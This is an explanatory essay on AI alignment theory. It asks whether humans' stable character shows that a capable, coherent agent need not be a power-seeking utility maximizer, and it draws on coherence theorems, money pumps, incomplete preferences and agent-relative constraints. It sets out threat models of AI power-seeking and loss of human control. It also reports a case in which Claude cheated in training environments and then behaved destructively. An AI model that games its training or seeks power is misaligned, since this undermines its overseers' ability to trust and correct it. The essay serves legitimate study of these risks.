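# Does stable human character show that a coherent agent need not be a maximizer?

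## What is the argument from human character, and whom does it answer?

The argument from human character is a reply to the claim that any sufficiently capable artificial intelligence (AI) system will act to maximize some outcome, and will seek power because power helps with almost any outcome. People look like a counterexample. They plan, invent things and run hospitals, and most of them keep a recognizable character for decades without directing everything they do toward one goal. Perhaps an AI system can also be capable and have a stable character without being a maximizer.

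Much of the worry about AI catastrophe rests on the claim that a coherent agent must be a maximizer, because this would mean that capability more or less suffices to make a system dangerous, whoever builds it. If the claim is false, the danger depends heavily on the character that training produces.

### The claim under attack

The classic statement comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), who argued that a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took special care. It would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would need to program it to be malicious. It would resist being turned off because its only standard is chess, and it can't play when it is off.

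The reasoning starts with self-defeating choices. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) describes a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That traveller will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever improving his lot by his own standards. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A diner with circular tastes pays a penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, accepts a free swap to onion, then a free swap back to mushroom, and ends up with the slice he started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy, here keeping the slice, does strictly better.

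An agent that is to avoid every loss of this kind, Omohundro says, must behave as if it maximizes expected utility. A utility function is a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

expected utility of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

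Suppose, adapting Yudkowsky's example, that Alice values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. A stranger offers to take her apple and flip a fair coin. Heads, she gets an orange; tails, she gets three plums. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, against 1 for keeping the apple, so she trades. That was easy, because either prize beats the apple. Now cut the tails prize to a single plum. The sum becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, and a maximizer of expected utility still trades, although half the time she will end up with something she likes less than what she had. (The scale is arbitrary. Double all the numbers and Alice makes the same choices.)

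Omohundro argues that self-improvement would make an AI system like Alice. He observes that business rivals and natural selection penalize only the irrationalities that some competitor is currently exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite its own code could look for every weakness in advance and remove the ones that take few resources to remove. He thinks this process, taken to its limit, would produce an expected-utility maximizer. Critics dispute that any theorem shows the system must become one, most bluntly in the post *There are no coherence theorems*.

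Maximizing easily leads to seeking power, because more resources help with most goals. The chess robot could use more computing resources, and it could use money for chess books and tutors, as Omohundro notes in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but they would still compete for energy if each project might fail for lack of it.

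The claim still has defenders. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book that building superhuman AI leads by default to loss of human control, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). A sceptical review, *Computers Don't Want* (2025), singles out the premise at issue here, that one may reason about an advanced AI as though it had desires, whether or not it has any. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes still expects ruthless superhuman AI in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), though the interviewer had sought him out because a new version of Claude Code, a programming assistant, was so capable and yet so friendly.

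### The reply in premises

In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asks, "Why can't AGI be like me?" AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. On this account, safety researchers picture an AGI as having a "wrapper", an outermost loop that holds one fixed goal and decides which abilities to use in its service. The wrapper doesn't supply those abilities. A system plays good chess because it has a routine for winning at chess, and an instruction to maximize paperclips doesn't help it play. People have such routines but lack the wrapper. Their goals change over the years, and they often welcome the change. Yet the same researchers treat the rise of humans over other apes as their model of a rapid gain in capability.

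Set out in numbered steps, with "outcome maximizer" for an agent that chooses its actions by searching for whatever best brings about a preferred state of the world, the argument runs:

1. People are coherent.
2. People are capable.
3. People are not outcome maximizers.
4. Therefore, coherence and capability do not require outcome maximization.

The argument from human character offers a counterexample to the claim that a coherent, capable agent must be an outcome maximizer, and its form is valid. One person who is coherent and capable but not an outcome maximizer would be enough, provided that each term keeps the same meaning throughout the argument.

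Grace challenges premise 3, that people are not outcome maximizers. She points out that strict utility maximization is computationally intractable, so no physical system does it, and anything that pushes toward a goal is at best a "pseudo-agent". Pseudo-agents lie on something like a spectrum. A thermostat is near one end, a thermostat that also works the windows is further along, and a system that upgrades your house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees is much further along. She doubts that humans are very far along, but finds them enough like utility maximizers "to be alarming". So premise 3 may be true only as a matter of degree, and a defender of the original claim can say that the degree changes as systems improve.

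### What "coherent" and "maximizer" mean

In this debate, "coherent" has three senses. The first is dispositional consistency, which is behaving in recognizably similar ways over time and across similar situations, as when people say that somebody acted just like herself. The second is preference consistency, which is having preferences that do not contradict one another. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A lacks it. The travelling and pizza stories concern this second sense. The third is the sustained pursuit of long projects. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, an essay by Byrnes, gives the example of an 18-year-old who plans to be a doctor in fifteen years and signs up for a chemistry class now.

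A person can easily have one of these without another. The pizza diner may be reliable and even-tempered. A drifter may have perfectly orderly preferences that concern only this week. Many people get through medical school while wanting incompatible things from the rest of their lives.

"Maximizer" can mean an outcome maximizer or a representable maximizer, which is an agent whose choices can be described as maximizing some utility function, whatever goes on inside it. Yudkowsky distinguishes the two with the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and wants only to save as many lives as he can. If Robert succeeds, his choices will fit some consistent price for a life. He might, for example, have taken every option that cost less than $500,000 per life and refused every option that cost more than $600,000. If no option fell between those figures, a price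 of $510,000 would describe his choices as well as one of $590,000. But Robert need not have a price in mind. He may find the idea taboo and just rearrange the budget until he can see no way to save anyone else.

It is very easy to be a representable maximizer, because any history of behavior fits a utility function that ranks that exact history above all others, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI* (2021) explains. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) sets out in full why, if the function may contain anything, calling an agent a maximizer gives no basis for predicting what it will do. Being an outcome maximizer is much harder. Grace describes a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house very reliably, and an observer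 could describe it as maximizing tidiness. But it isn't an outcome maximizer, because it would never find a strange new way to get the house tidy and would have no use for extra resources such as a mining empire.

Omohundro's claim that coherence requires maximizing is about preference consistency, so the argument from character does not answer it. A reader accepts premise 1 because the people she knows stay much the same from one year to the next, which is dispositional consistency. If she also accepts the other premises, she can conclude only that dispositional consistency does not require maximizing, and Omohundro never said that it does.

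Confusing the two senses of "maximizer" does as much damage. If people's preferences are consistent in the full sense that expected-utility theory requires, then some utility function describes their choices, and they are representable maximizers. Premise 3 then holds only if "maximizer" means "outcome maximizer". Omohundro's side can make the opposite mistake of treating a representable maximizer as an outcome maximizer. The argument from self-defeating choices shows at most that a competent agent behaves as if it had a utility function, but concluding that the agent will seek power requires that it actually look for means to an end.

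The argument therefore answers the claim directly only if premise 1 is about preference consistency, premise 3 is about outcome maximization, and neither meaning changes along the way. On that reading, premise 1 is false if taken strictly. In the Allais paradox, which Yudkowsky presents with slightly adapted numbers, most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. In a separate group, most prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first preference means that u($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). Halving both sides makes 0.5 × u($1 million) greater than 0.45 × u($5 million), which is the reverse of the second preference. No single utility function fits both majorities. Yudkowsky shows how someone with both preferences would pay one penny to flip a switch and another penny to flip it back.

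So a defender of the original claim has the obvious reply that inconsistent preferences keep people from being maximizers, and that a more capable agent would resolve the inconsistencies. Whether people are consistent enough for premise 1 to hold has to be measured.

"Coherent" can also mean pursuing long projects. In that sense, doctors are good evidence against the related claim that only an outcome maximizer could finish long and difficult work. The argument from human character still does not address Omohundro's reasoning about self-defeating choices.

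### How much people can prove

A sound version of the argument can support conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that an agent can be coherent and capable without being an outcome maximizer. A stronger one is that most ways of producing a capable mind would produce such an agent. The strongest is that trained AI systems will be such agents.

Human character is direct evidence only that a coherent agent can exist without being a maximizer, since one real case is enough to show that. It is much weaker evidence that such agents are likely than the number of people suggests. Billions of humans share one evolutionary history and broadly similar childhoods, which makes them closer to a single observation than to billions. Inconsistent agents may also face steady pressure toward maximizing. AI Impacts compares such an agent to two people who keep taking turns at the wheel and want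 to go to different towns; they waste fuel, and a more consistent driver gets further. For the waste to change an agent, though, the agent must detect the inconsistency, lose enough by it to care, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. People can seldom alter their own preferences, but a system that rewrites itself might be able to.

Byrnes agrees that people are not ruthless maximizers, but he still expects the worst from the kind of trained AI he foresees. He proposes that people are different because the human brain has an "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant to do what one's friends and idols would admire, even when they are not there. The future doctor signs up for chemistry because she feels proud of the plan today. Byrnes expects the AI to lack any such reward unless its programmers deliberately put one in, which nobody yet knows how to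 do. The theory is speculative, but his argument is structurally sound, because the human case shows what one mechanism can do and an AI system may not have that mechanism. He acknowledges that today's language models, which learn from human writing, show something like Approval Reward, but he does not predict whether it would last.

### Amodei's objection and the worry he keeps

That exception covers the AI systems now in use, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of mostly human writing, and is adjusted whenever it predicts badly. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, in the voice of almost any kind of character. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely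 when it earns a higher score. The score may come from people's ratings, another model's judgment, or an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Pretraining therefore supplies human patterns of thought and speech, while reinforcement learning can reward results however the model gets them. If training is going to push a model toward outcome maximization, reinforcement learning is an obvious place for it to happen. The outline of the Byrnes interview calls post-training a "thin layer" of consequentialism, meaning choice by results.

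In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, took up a version of the power-seeking argument that fits this kind of training. A model learns to reach many different goals in many different environments, and gaining power helps in most of them, so the model develops a general tendency to seek power. Amodei thinks proponents of this view mistake a vague conceptual argument for a proof. Its hidden assumption, he writes, is that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist manner. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically messier than that. On his account, models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from pretraining, and post-training mostly selects among these, a hypothesis called the persona selection model.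 Post-training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that the model need not derive its methods purely from the goal. He therefore rejects the view that dangerous misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

This is the argument from human character with the model in place of the person. It tries to establish the strongest conclusion, the one about trained systems, and it appropriately relies on evidence about those systems. But much of that evidence comes from Amodei's own company, and he says only that post-training "is believed to" work by selection.

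He still has a more moderate worry, which is that models develop strange behaviors for many reasons. Some of those behaviors will be focused and persistent, more so as models learn to complete longer tasks, and some will be destructive. A model might absorb the plot of too many stories about AI rebellion. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or it might have a paranoid or power-hungry personality. None of this requires the model to be an outcome maximizer. Peter Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue similarly in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*.

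In one of Amodei's examples, character itself caused the harm. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated and went on to other destructive behavior, as if it had concluded that it must be a "bad person". Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that cheating in those environments was welcome, because it helped the researchers understand them.

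Amodei can hold both parts of this position because he uses "coherent" in all three senses. His doubt about a single "coherent" goal concerns consistent preferences. The "long-term coherence" he expects to grow is the ability to see long tasks through, and the "coherent, wholesome, and balanced psychology" he hopes to train is a steady character. A model could have that ability and a steady character without consistent preferences, as many people seem to, and still be dangerous if its character were bad. He notes that some humans also do severe harm. The comparison with humans is less comforting than it sounds, because humans vary enormously, whereas AI systems share training methods and may descend from a handful of base models, so many of them could go wrong in the same way at once.

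## Do coherence theorems say that a coherent agent must maximize?

Omohundro's claim borrows much of its authority from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The theorem is about an agent that compares lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. (A certain outcome is a lottery with one entry.) It rests on four axioms about the agent's preferences:

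- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. It either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when X is likely enough, and loses to Y when Z is likely enough.
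- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it keeps that preference when the same chance of some third lottery Z dilutes both.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

Alice, who traded fruit in the previous section, illustrates where the numbers come from. She likes oranges best, then apples, then plums. If we give the orange a utility of 1 and the plum 0, we can find the apple's utility by offering her a choice between an apple and a gamble on an orange or a plum, and slowly raising the chance of the orange. Completeness guarantees that she can compare the two options at every probability, and continuity helps to guarantee a probability at which she is indifferent. That probability is the apple's utility. On the values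 used earlier (orange 2, apple 1, plum 0.5), it is one third, because 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 1. Independence then lets her replace the apple with that gamble inside any larger lottery.

So the utility function summarizes preferences that Alice already has. Telling her to maximize expected utility would be pointless, because if she satisfies the axioms she already does, and if she doesn't, she has no such function to maximize. The theorem also contains nothing about losses or competence. To reach Omohundro's conclusion, one must also show that a competent agent will satisfy the axioms, which people usually try to do with a money pump argument.

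### What a money pump establishes

The diner who swapped pizza slices in a circle was caught in a money pump. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and pays $1 for each swap to an option it prefers, it swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A. It ends up with A again, $3 poorer.

Few people would defend those preferences. But this money pump works only on preferences that run in a circle, and transitivity requires more than the absence of circles. The pump also doesn't show that a coherent agent's preferences must be complete. The AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote out a small coherence theorem about an agent that names a price for moving between any two possible worlds. As he acknowledged, this setup assumes complete preferences.

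To lose money this way, the agent must also meet someone who will run the pump. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites an economic argument that competitive markets eliminate traders who live off money pumps, which would protect the people those traders exploit.

A money pump also requires that the agent care about where it ends up. AI Impacts gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She is back where she started with less money, as if she had been pumped, but she wanted to see Paris. Similarly, an agent that wanted the round trip from A through C and B has lost nothing. Any series of choices can be excused this way, by supposing that the agent wanted the series itself.

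### A utility function for a twitching robot

Shah shows how to write down the function that fits any behavior whatever. Take a history to be the full sequence of what the agent observes and does, and define:

U(history) = 1 if the agent does, at every step, what it would in fact do there

U(history) = 0 otherwise

The agent's actual behavior scores 1, the highest possible score, so a robot that lies on the floor and twitches is a perfect maximizer of expected utility. (The function has to score whole histories. If it gave a point for each correct twitch, a robot that could prolong its life by holding still once would score higher by doing so, because it could twitch more later.) *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) calls this kind of description trivial.

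This is why we can predict so little about an agent from the fact that it can be represented as a maximizer. The twitching robot maximizes some utility function, but it has no plans for its future twitching and won't guard its battery. A robot that searched for ways to bring about as much twitching as possible would also maximize some utility function, and it would guard its battery. Shah agrees that a superintelligent version of this second robot would be dangerous. He does expect a system to pursue goals in the ordinary sense if it contains an explicit utility function and consults it, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to describe goals. But that expectation depends on how the system works internally, which the axioms don't cover.

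The same limit applies to recent work on language models. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training models with penalties that reach zero exactly when a model's answers fit the axioms of rational choice. These penalties supplement other training signals, because coherence does not restrict which objective a model has, and a fully consistent model could still have the wrong one.

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's construction but thinks it misses a connection. He considers a system goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximizer. One could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is far quicker to ask what one would play to win. In contrast, a short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly predicts the twitching robot perfectly. A program that modelled the whole universe and then picked the action with the highest score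 on Shah's function would be much longer and no more accurate. Fernandez expects most systems more intelligent than people to resemble the chess program.

Shah objected that this is partly a fact about the person doing the predicting. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by assuming the laptops have goals, yet they have no reason to fear that laptops will seize power. Fernandez answered that the danger depends on how powerful an optimizer the best model describes, so a mouse can be goal-directed and harmless. His test of program length avoids most of Shah's objection, since the length of the shortest program hardly depends on who measures it. But the test is of little use in advance, because anyone who has found the shortest program that predicts a system already knows how the system will behave.

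Shah has conceded that the claim gains content if we know what an agent would do in situations that never arise. Some utility function always fits a single record of behavior, but if the function must assign values to goods rather than to histories, there may be none that fits an agent's responses to many different offers of the same few goods. That restriction is an assumption about what the agent cares about, and it has to come from outside the theorem.

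### Options that an agent cannot rank

The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for a theorem showing that any agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and concluded that there isn't one. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and later theorems by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey link axioms to utility functions, but none of them is about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that the policies no other policy dominates are those that maximize expected utility under some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive.

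Shah replied that a valid theorem remains: if an agent has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies, it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley agreed, but they still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or only left an assumption unstated. The assumption itself matters more than whether those writers were mistaken.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), the usual defence of completeness is that people do make choices. But someone can choose without having ranked the options. Thornley asks his readers to compare two pots of ten dollar bills. Most people are indifferent between them, and would prefer either pot if it gained an extra dollar. Then he asks them to compare a Fabergé egg with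 a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. It differs from indifference, which any improvement to one option would end, however small.

No utility function can represent a gap of this kind. If the lack of a preference meant equal utility, the album would have the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar. Those two options would then have equal utility, but the owner prefers the egg with the dollar.

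A dealer may be able to exploit her. She holds A+, and he offers her B for it. Because she doesn't prefer A+ to B, she may accept. He then offers her A for B, and she may accept again. If she does, she has paid a dollar to get her own egg back, even though she knew from the start that both offers were coming.

However, she could have refused either trade without going against any of her preferences, whereas the circular agent made each trade because it preferred what it was getting. *Absolutist AI* (2023), citing the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, notes that agents who violate completeness may pursue dominated strategies, but that nobody can show they must. This weakens the case for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume completeness.

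Thornley's remedy is a rule against taking any option worse than one already turned down. The owner has given up A+, so she refuses A and keeps the album. She loses nothing by refusing, because she never preferred the egg to the album.

The rule also never requires her to act against her preferences, if she can see the offers coming and her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose she has turned down A+ and now has to choose between C and D, and the rule forbids C because C is worse than A+. This goes against her preferences only if she prefers C to D. But then D is also worse than A+, so she gave up A+ for a choice between two worse options, which she wouldn't have done if she had seen the offers coming.

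Gustafsson objects to such rules because he thinks only the options an agent can still reach bear on whether its choice is rational, and A+ is no longer available by the time the dealer offers the egg for the album. Thornley answers that he is predicting what advanced machines will do, regardless of what rationality requires of them. A machine that remembers its past choices could follow the rule. Thornley's answer is enough for the question of whether a capable agent could have incomplete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and take the success of such rules as a reason to doubt Gustafsson's principle.

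### Would a capable agent fill its gaps?

A more troubling reply grants that such an agent can avoid losses but argues that it still passes up gains. John Wentworth once defended incomplete preferences as harmless. In *Why Not Subagents?* he says that Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise, and he explains why using the example of a pizza that he and a friend, David, have to share.

Both men like sausage best and plain cheese least. In between, John ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, and David ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. Strangers offer them random replacements for whatever pizza they have, and either man can veto a swap. As a pair they have a gap between mushroom and anchovy and another between anchovy and pepperoni. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by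 way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

They can do better by signing a contract before the offers begin. With some probability, John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and with another, David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the two probabilities so that anchovy stays as likely as before and some of the chance of mushroom shifts to pepperoni. Neighboring pizzas differ by 1 on each man's scale, so if the contract shifts ten percentage points, each man gains 0.1. If both men give up their vetoes, the pair ranks every topping, and a utility function describes its preferences. Wentworth concludes that an agent with gaps in its preferences has an incentive to bind or rewrite itself until the gaps are gone.

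Thornley replied that the gain comes from a poor decision rule. John and David refuse every step that either of them dislikes, without considering where it leads. A more careful agent compares whole sequences of trades. It rules out a sequence if another is at least as good by all of the agent's standards and better by at least one, then picks freely from the rest. This agent would accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni without a contract.

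Wentworth replied that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. Thornley treats this uncertainty like any other gamble. If the chance of a later offer of A+ is one half, then taking B now amounts to a lottery between A+ and B, and the agent can compare that lottery with its other options. The agent will sometimes regret its choice, but an agent with complete preferences has the same regrets.

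Thornley concedes that a far-sighted designer shaping a short-sighted agent can have reason to complete the agent's preferences, and that training may make this hard to avoid. This concession matters a good deal for AI. Wentworth also noticed that an agent following Thornley's rules behaves more and more like one with complete preferences as it turns down more options. Thornley accepts this, but thinks the process might take very long or never finish.

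The contract helps only when trades are frequent and reversible enough for losses on one swap to be recovered on another. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* pointed out that John would not trade his life for David's, nor David his for John's, and it is hard to see what contract would help them.

### Grace's pressure toward goals

Grace's reply for AI Impacts starts from the twitching robot. She observes that Shah's argument concerns what coherence logically implies, but prediction depends on what coherence makes likely. Coherence could make some behaviors much more common even if it rules none out.

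She also denies that an agent is coherent merely because an observer can find a function that fits its behavior. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

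An assistant program could be in the same condition. Suppose it buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for limiting her to evenings. She now pays $6 a week for less than she had at $5. The program may have preferred exactly that sequence. But if it values both gym access and money and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and a better-run competitor may drive it out of the market.

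Grace expects such repairs to leave an agent much as it was, but less wasteful and so usually better at reaching its goals. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on about twelve. It is very unlikely to start wanting to make one elaborate sequence of trades, or to ride dolphins.

In his response, Shah agrees that an agent with weak goals may come under pressure to have stronger ones, which he had never meant to deny. He was objecting to inferring that a system has goals because it is intelligent. He doubts, for example, that GPT-3, an early language model, cared about anything. He thinks the argument works if one assumes that an agent cares about fairly simple things, but that assumption already makes the agent goal-directed. Grace accepts that a system with no goals at all probably faces no such pressure, and neither of them claims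 to know how strong the pressure is on other systems.

People have goals, so the pressure toward coherence should act on them. Grace notes that it has evidently been too weak to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that they persistently fail the Allais test. She is cautious about extending this to machines, since well-designed computers have quickly done things that took evolution ages, and a machine may be able to repair itself more easily than a person can.

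### Is maximizing even a good ideal?

All this leaves open whether a capable agent would benefit from becoming a maximizer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected utility theory is a poor standard for both people and machines. Part of their case makes Grace's point that strict maximization is intractable more precise. They cite a result by Camara (2022) that an agent can compute choices that obey the axioms within a reasonable time for some simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others. With a utility function from that large class, the agent must either use approximations that break the axioms or obey the axioms and do badly by its original goals.

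They also object that expected utility theory covers how an agent should satisfy its preferences but not which preferences it should have. People form their preferences from values and reasons, and the theory applies only after they have done so.

They base their positive proposal on human roles. A person has one set of priorities as a parent and another at work, and within each role she can usually say how much of one thing she would give up for another. She may have no fixed rate for trading the priorities of one role against those of the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this being locally coherent, and they would like AI tools to work the same way.

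Suppose a system's reward for a given state depends on the context, and the system maximizes its total reward over its whole working life. It then has a reason to steer its users toward contexts where reward comes easily, and might persuade them to ask for simpler things. The proposed solution, which builds on Thornley's work, is to put preferential gaps between the contexts. The system ranks outcomes fully within each sequence of contexts but has no preference between one sequence and another, so it gains nothing by steering users between them. Its proponents admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

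If people are like this, the ordinary person is coherent enough to run a household and a department without maximizing any single quantity across both. That would help the argument from human character, because Premise 1 could then hold in a substantive sense. Her preferences would never form a cycle, yet she could not even be represented as a maximizer over the things she chooses between.

### What people's choices could reveal

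It is hard to tell from ordinary choices whether people really have such gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the data developers use to align AI systems generally come from people who had to pick one of two answers and could not call them incomparable. Similarly, a shopper's receipt for a jar of jam looks the same whether she preferred that jar, was indifferent, or gave up trying to decide.

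Thornley's extra dollar suggests a better experiment. Suppose someone chooses the egg over the album, then trades the egg for the album when she gets the chance, which is evidence that she strictly prefers neither. The experimenter then offers her the egg and a dollar for the album. If she was indifferent between the two, she should accept, because the offer is now worth a dollar more. If she keeps the album, she has a preferential gap.

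Circular preferences are easier to detect, at least when an experimenter fixes in advance what the utility function may be about. Tests such as GARP do this by looking only at purchases on a budget, which rules out functions like the twitching robot's. But a person who passed every such test would have shown only that she is a representable maximizer. To find out whether she is an outcome maximizer, an observer would have to watch what she does when her usual methods stop working, and whether she collects money and influence she has no present use for.

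## Is character about how one acts or about what one wants to bring about?

An honest person does not lie, whereas a lie minimizer wants the world to contain as few lies as possible. They usually act alike, because the easiest way to reduce the number of lies is not to tell any, but they act differently when a lie would prevent other lies.

Suppose Nora works in a sales office where five colleagues are each about to phone a customer and falsely claim that a product is in stock. If Nora lies to the manager that the phone lines are down, he will send everybody home before they can call. The table shows what Nora would do in this case and in three variations on it if she were honest, and what she would do if she were a lie minimizer.

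| Situation | Honest Nora | Lie-minimizing Nora |
|---|---|---|
| One lie now would prevent five lies by others | Doesn't lie. Her rule covers what she says, and the five lies would be her colleagues'. | Lies, because one lie is fewer than five. |
| A true remark now would prevent the five lies | May make the remark, but could keep quiet without being dishonest. | Makes the remark, because no lies is fewer than five. |
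| One lie now would keep her from telling five next week | Doesn't lie. Her rule applies today, whatever happens next week. | Lies. It doesn't matter to her who tells a lie or when. |
| Someone offers her money to police what the office says | Has no use for it, as far as honesty goes. | Takes it, because it will prevent more lies. |

Both versions of Nora have dispositional consistency. The lie minimizer is an outcome maximizer, yet someone who had worked beside her for years could predict her very well. So a stable character isn't evidence against maximizing unless we know what kind of character it is, and the argument from human character works only if people are mostly like the honest Nora.

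### A rule for acting and a ranking of worlds

We can state the difference exactly using notation from Dietrich and List's *What Matters and How it Matters* (2017). They use the notation for theories of which acts are permissible, but point out that it has the same form as the functions decision theorists use to describe actual choices.

A disposition over actions is a rule R that assigns to each situation K the set R(K) of available actions the agent is willing to take.

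A preference over world-states is a ranking of possible worlds that stays the same from one situation to the next. The agent looks at the world each available action would lead to and takes an action whose world ranks at least as high as all the others:

R(K) = {x available in K : the outcome of x ranks at least as high as the outcome of y, for every y available in K}

So every ranking generates a rule, at least when there are finitely many options, but some rules don't come from any ranking. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a polite guest never takes the biggest piece of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small piece, she may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece is gone, the medium one is now the biggest, so she may take only the small one. No ranking of the pieces can explain both cases, because the first requires medium and small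 to be level and the second requires small to be above medium.

An agent who settles for "good enough" has the same problem. In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) imagines an agent who accepts any option with at least 80 percent of the well-being of the best one available. If the options have well-being of 120, 100 and 80, the threshold is 96, so the agent accepts 120 and 100 and rejects 80. If the 120 is replaced with a 60, the threshold drops to 80, and the agent accepts both 100 and 80.

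Brown proves that a rule comes from a single complete ranking of worlds exactly when it meets three conditions. It must always permit at least one option. If it permits x and forbids y when both are available, it must never permit y while x is available (the cake guest and the 80-percent agent both break this condition). And given the same available worlds, it must permit the same ones whoever is choosing. Honesty fails the last condition. Suppose Nora lies and her colleague Omar doesn't in one world, while Omar lies and Nora doesn't in another. Honesty requires Nora to choose the second world and Omar the first, and no single ranking of the two worlds can produce both choices.

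Philosophers call a rule of this sort an agent-relative constraint. It forbids someone to do something even to prevent several others from doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the case of Abe, who could stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. Common sense holds that he shouldn't. Counting broken promises as bad doesn't explain why, because two broken promises are worse than one. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the same point about rights. Someone who tries to minimize the total number of violations has what he called a "utilitarianism of rights", and will violate one person's rights whenever that prevents two violations elsewhere. The lie minimizer likewise will lie whenever that prevents two lies elsewhere.

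If a thousand people each wanted to minimize the total number of lies told, they would share a goal, and could pool their money and divide up the work. Honest people have a rule in common, but following it doesn't give them a shared goal to pool their money for.

### Writing honesty as a utility function

Nora's honesty can still be turned into a utility function, if the function is allowed to mention her. Philosophers call this "consequentializing". The recipe comes from Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*: take whatever features of an action a moral theory treats as relevant, and build them into the consequences. For Nora, the result might be

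U(world, for Nora, now) = −10 × (lies Nora tells now) − 1 × (all other lies)

Telling the manager that the phones are down scores −10. Keeping quiet scores −5, so she keeps quiet. Omar's function has the same form with his own name in it, which gets around the problem of the two worlds. Sen proposed rankings that differ from one evaluator to another in 1983, and there is a natural rationale for them: Abe is responsible for his own promises in a way that he isn't for Bert's. (Honesty doesn't require the second term. I include it, an author might say, only to let Nora dislike other people's lies and still refuse.)

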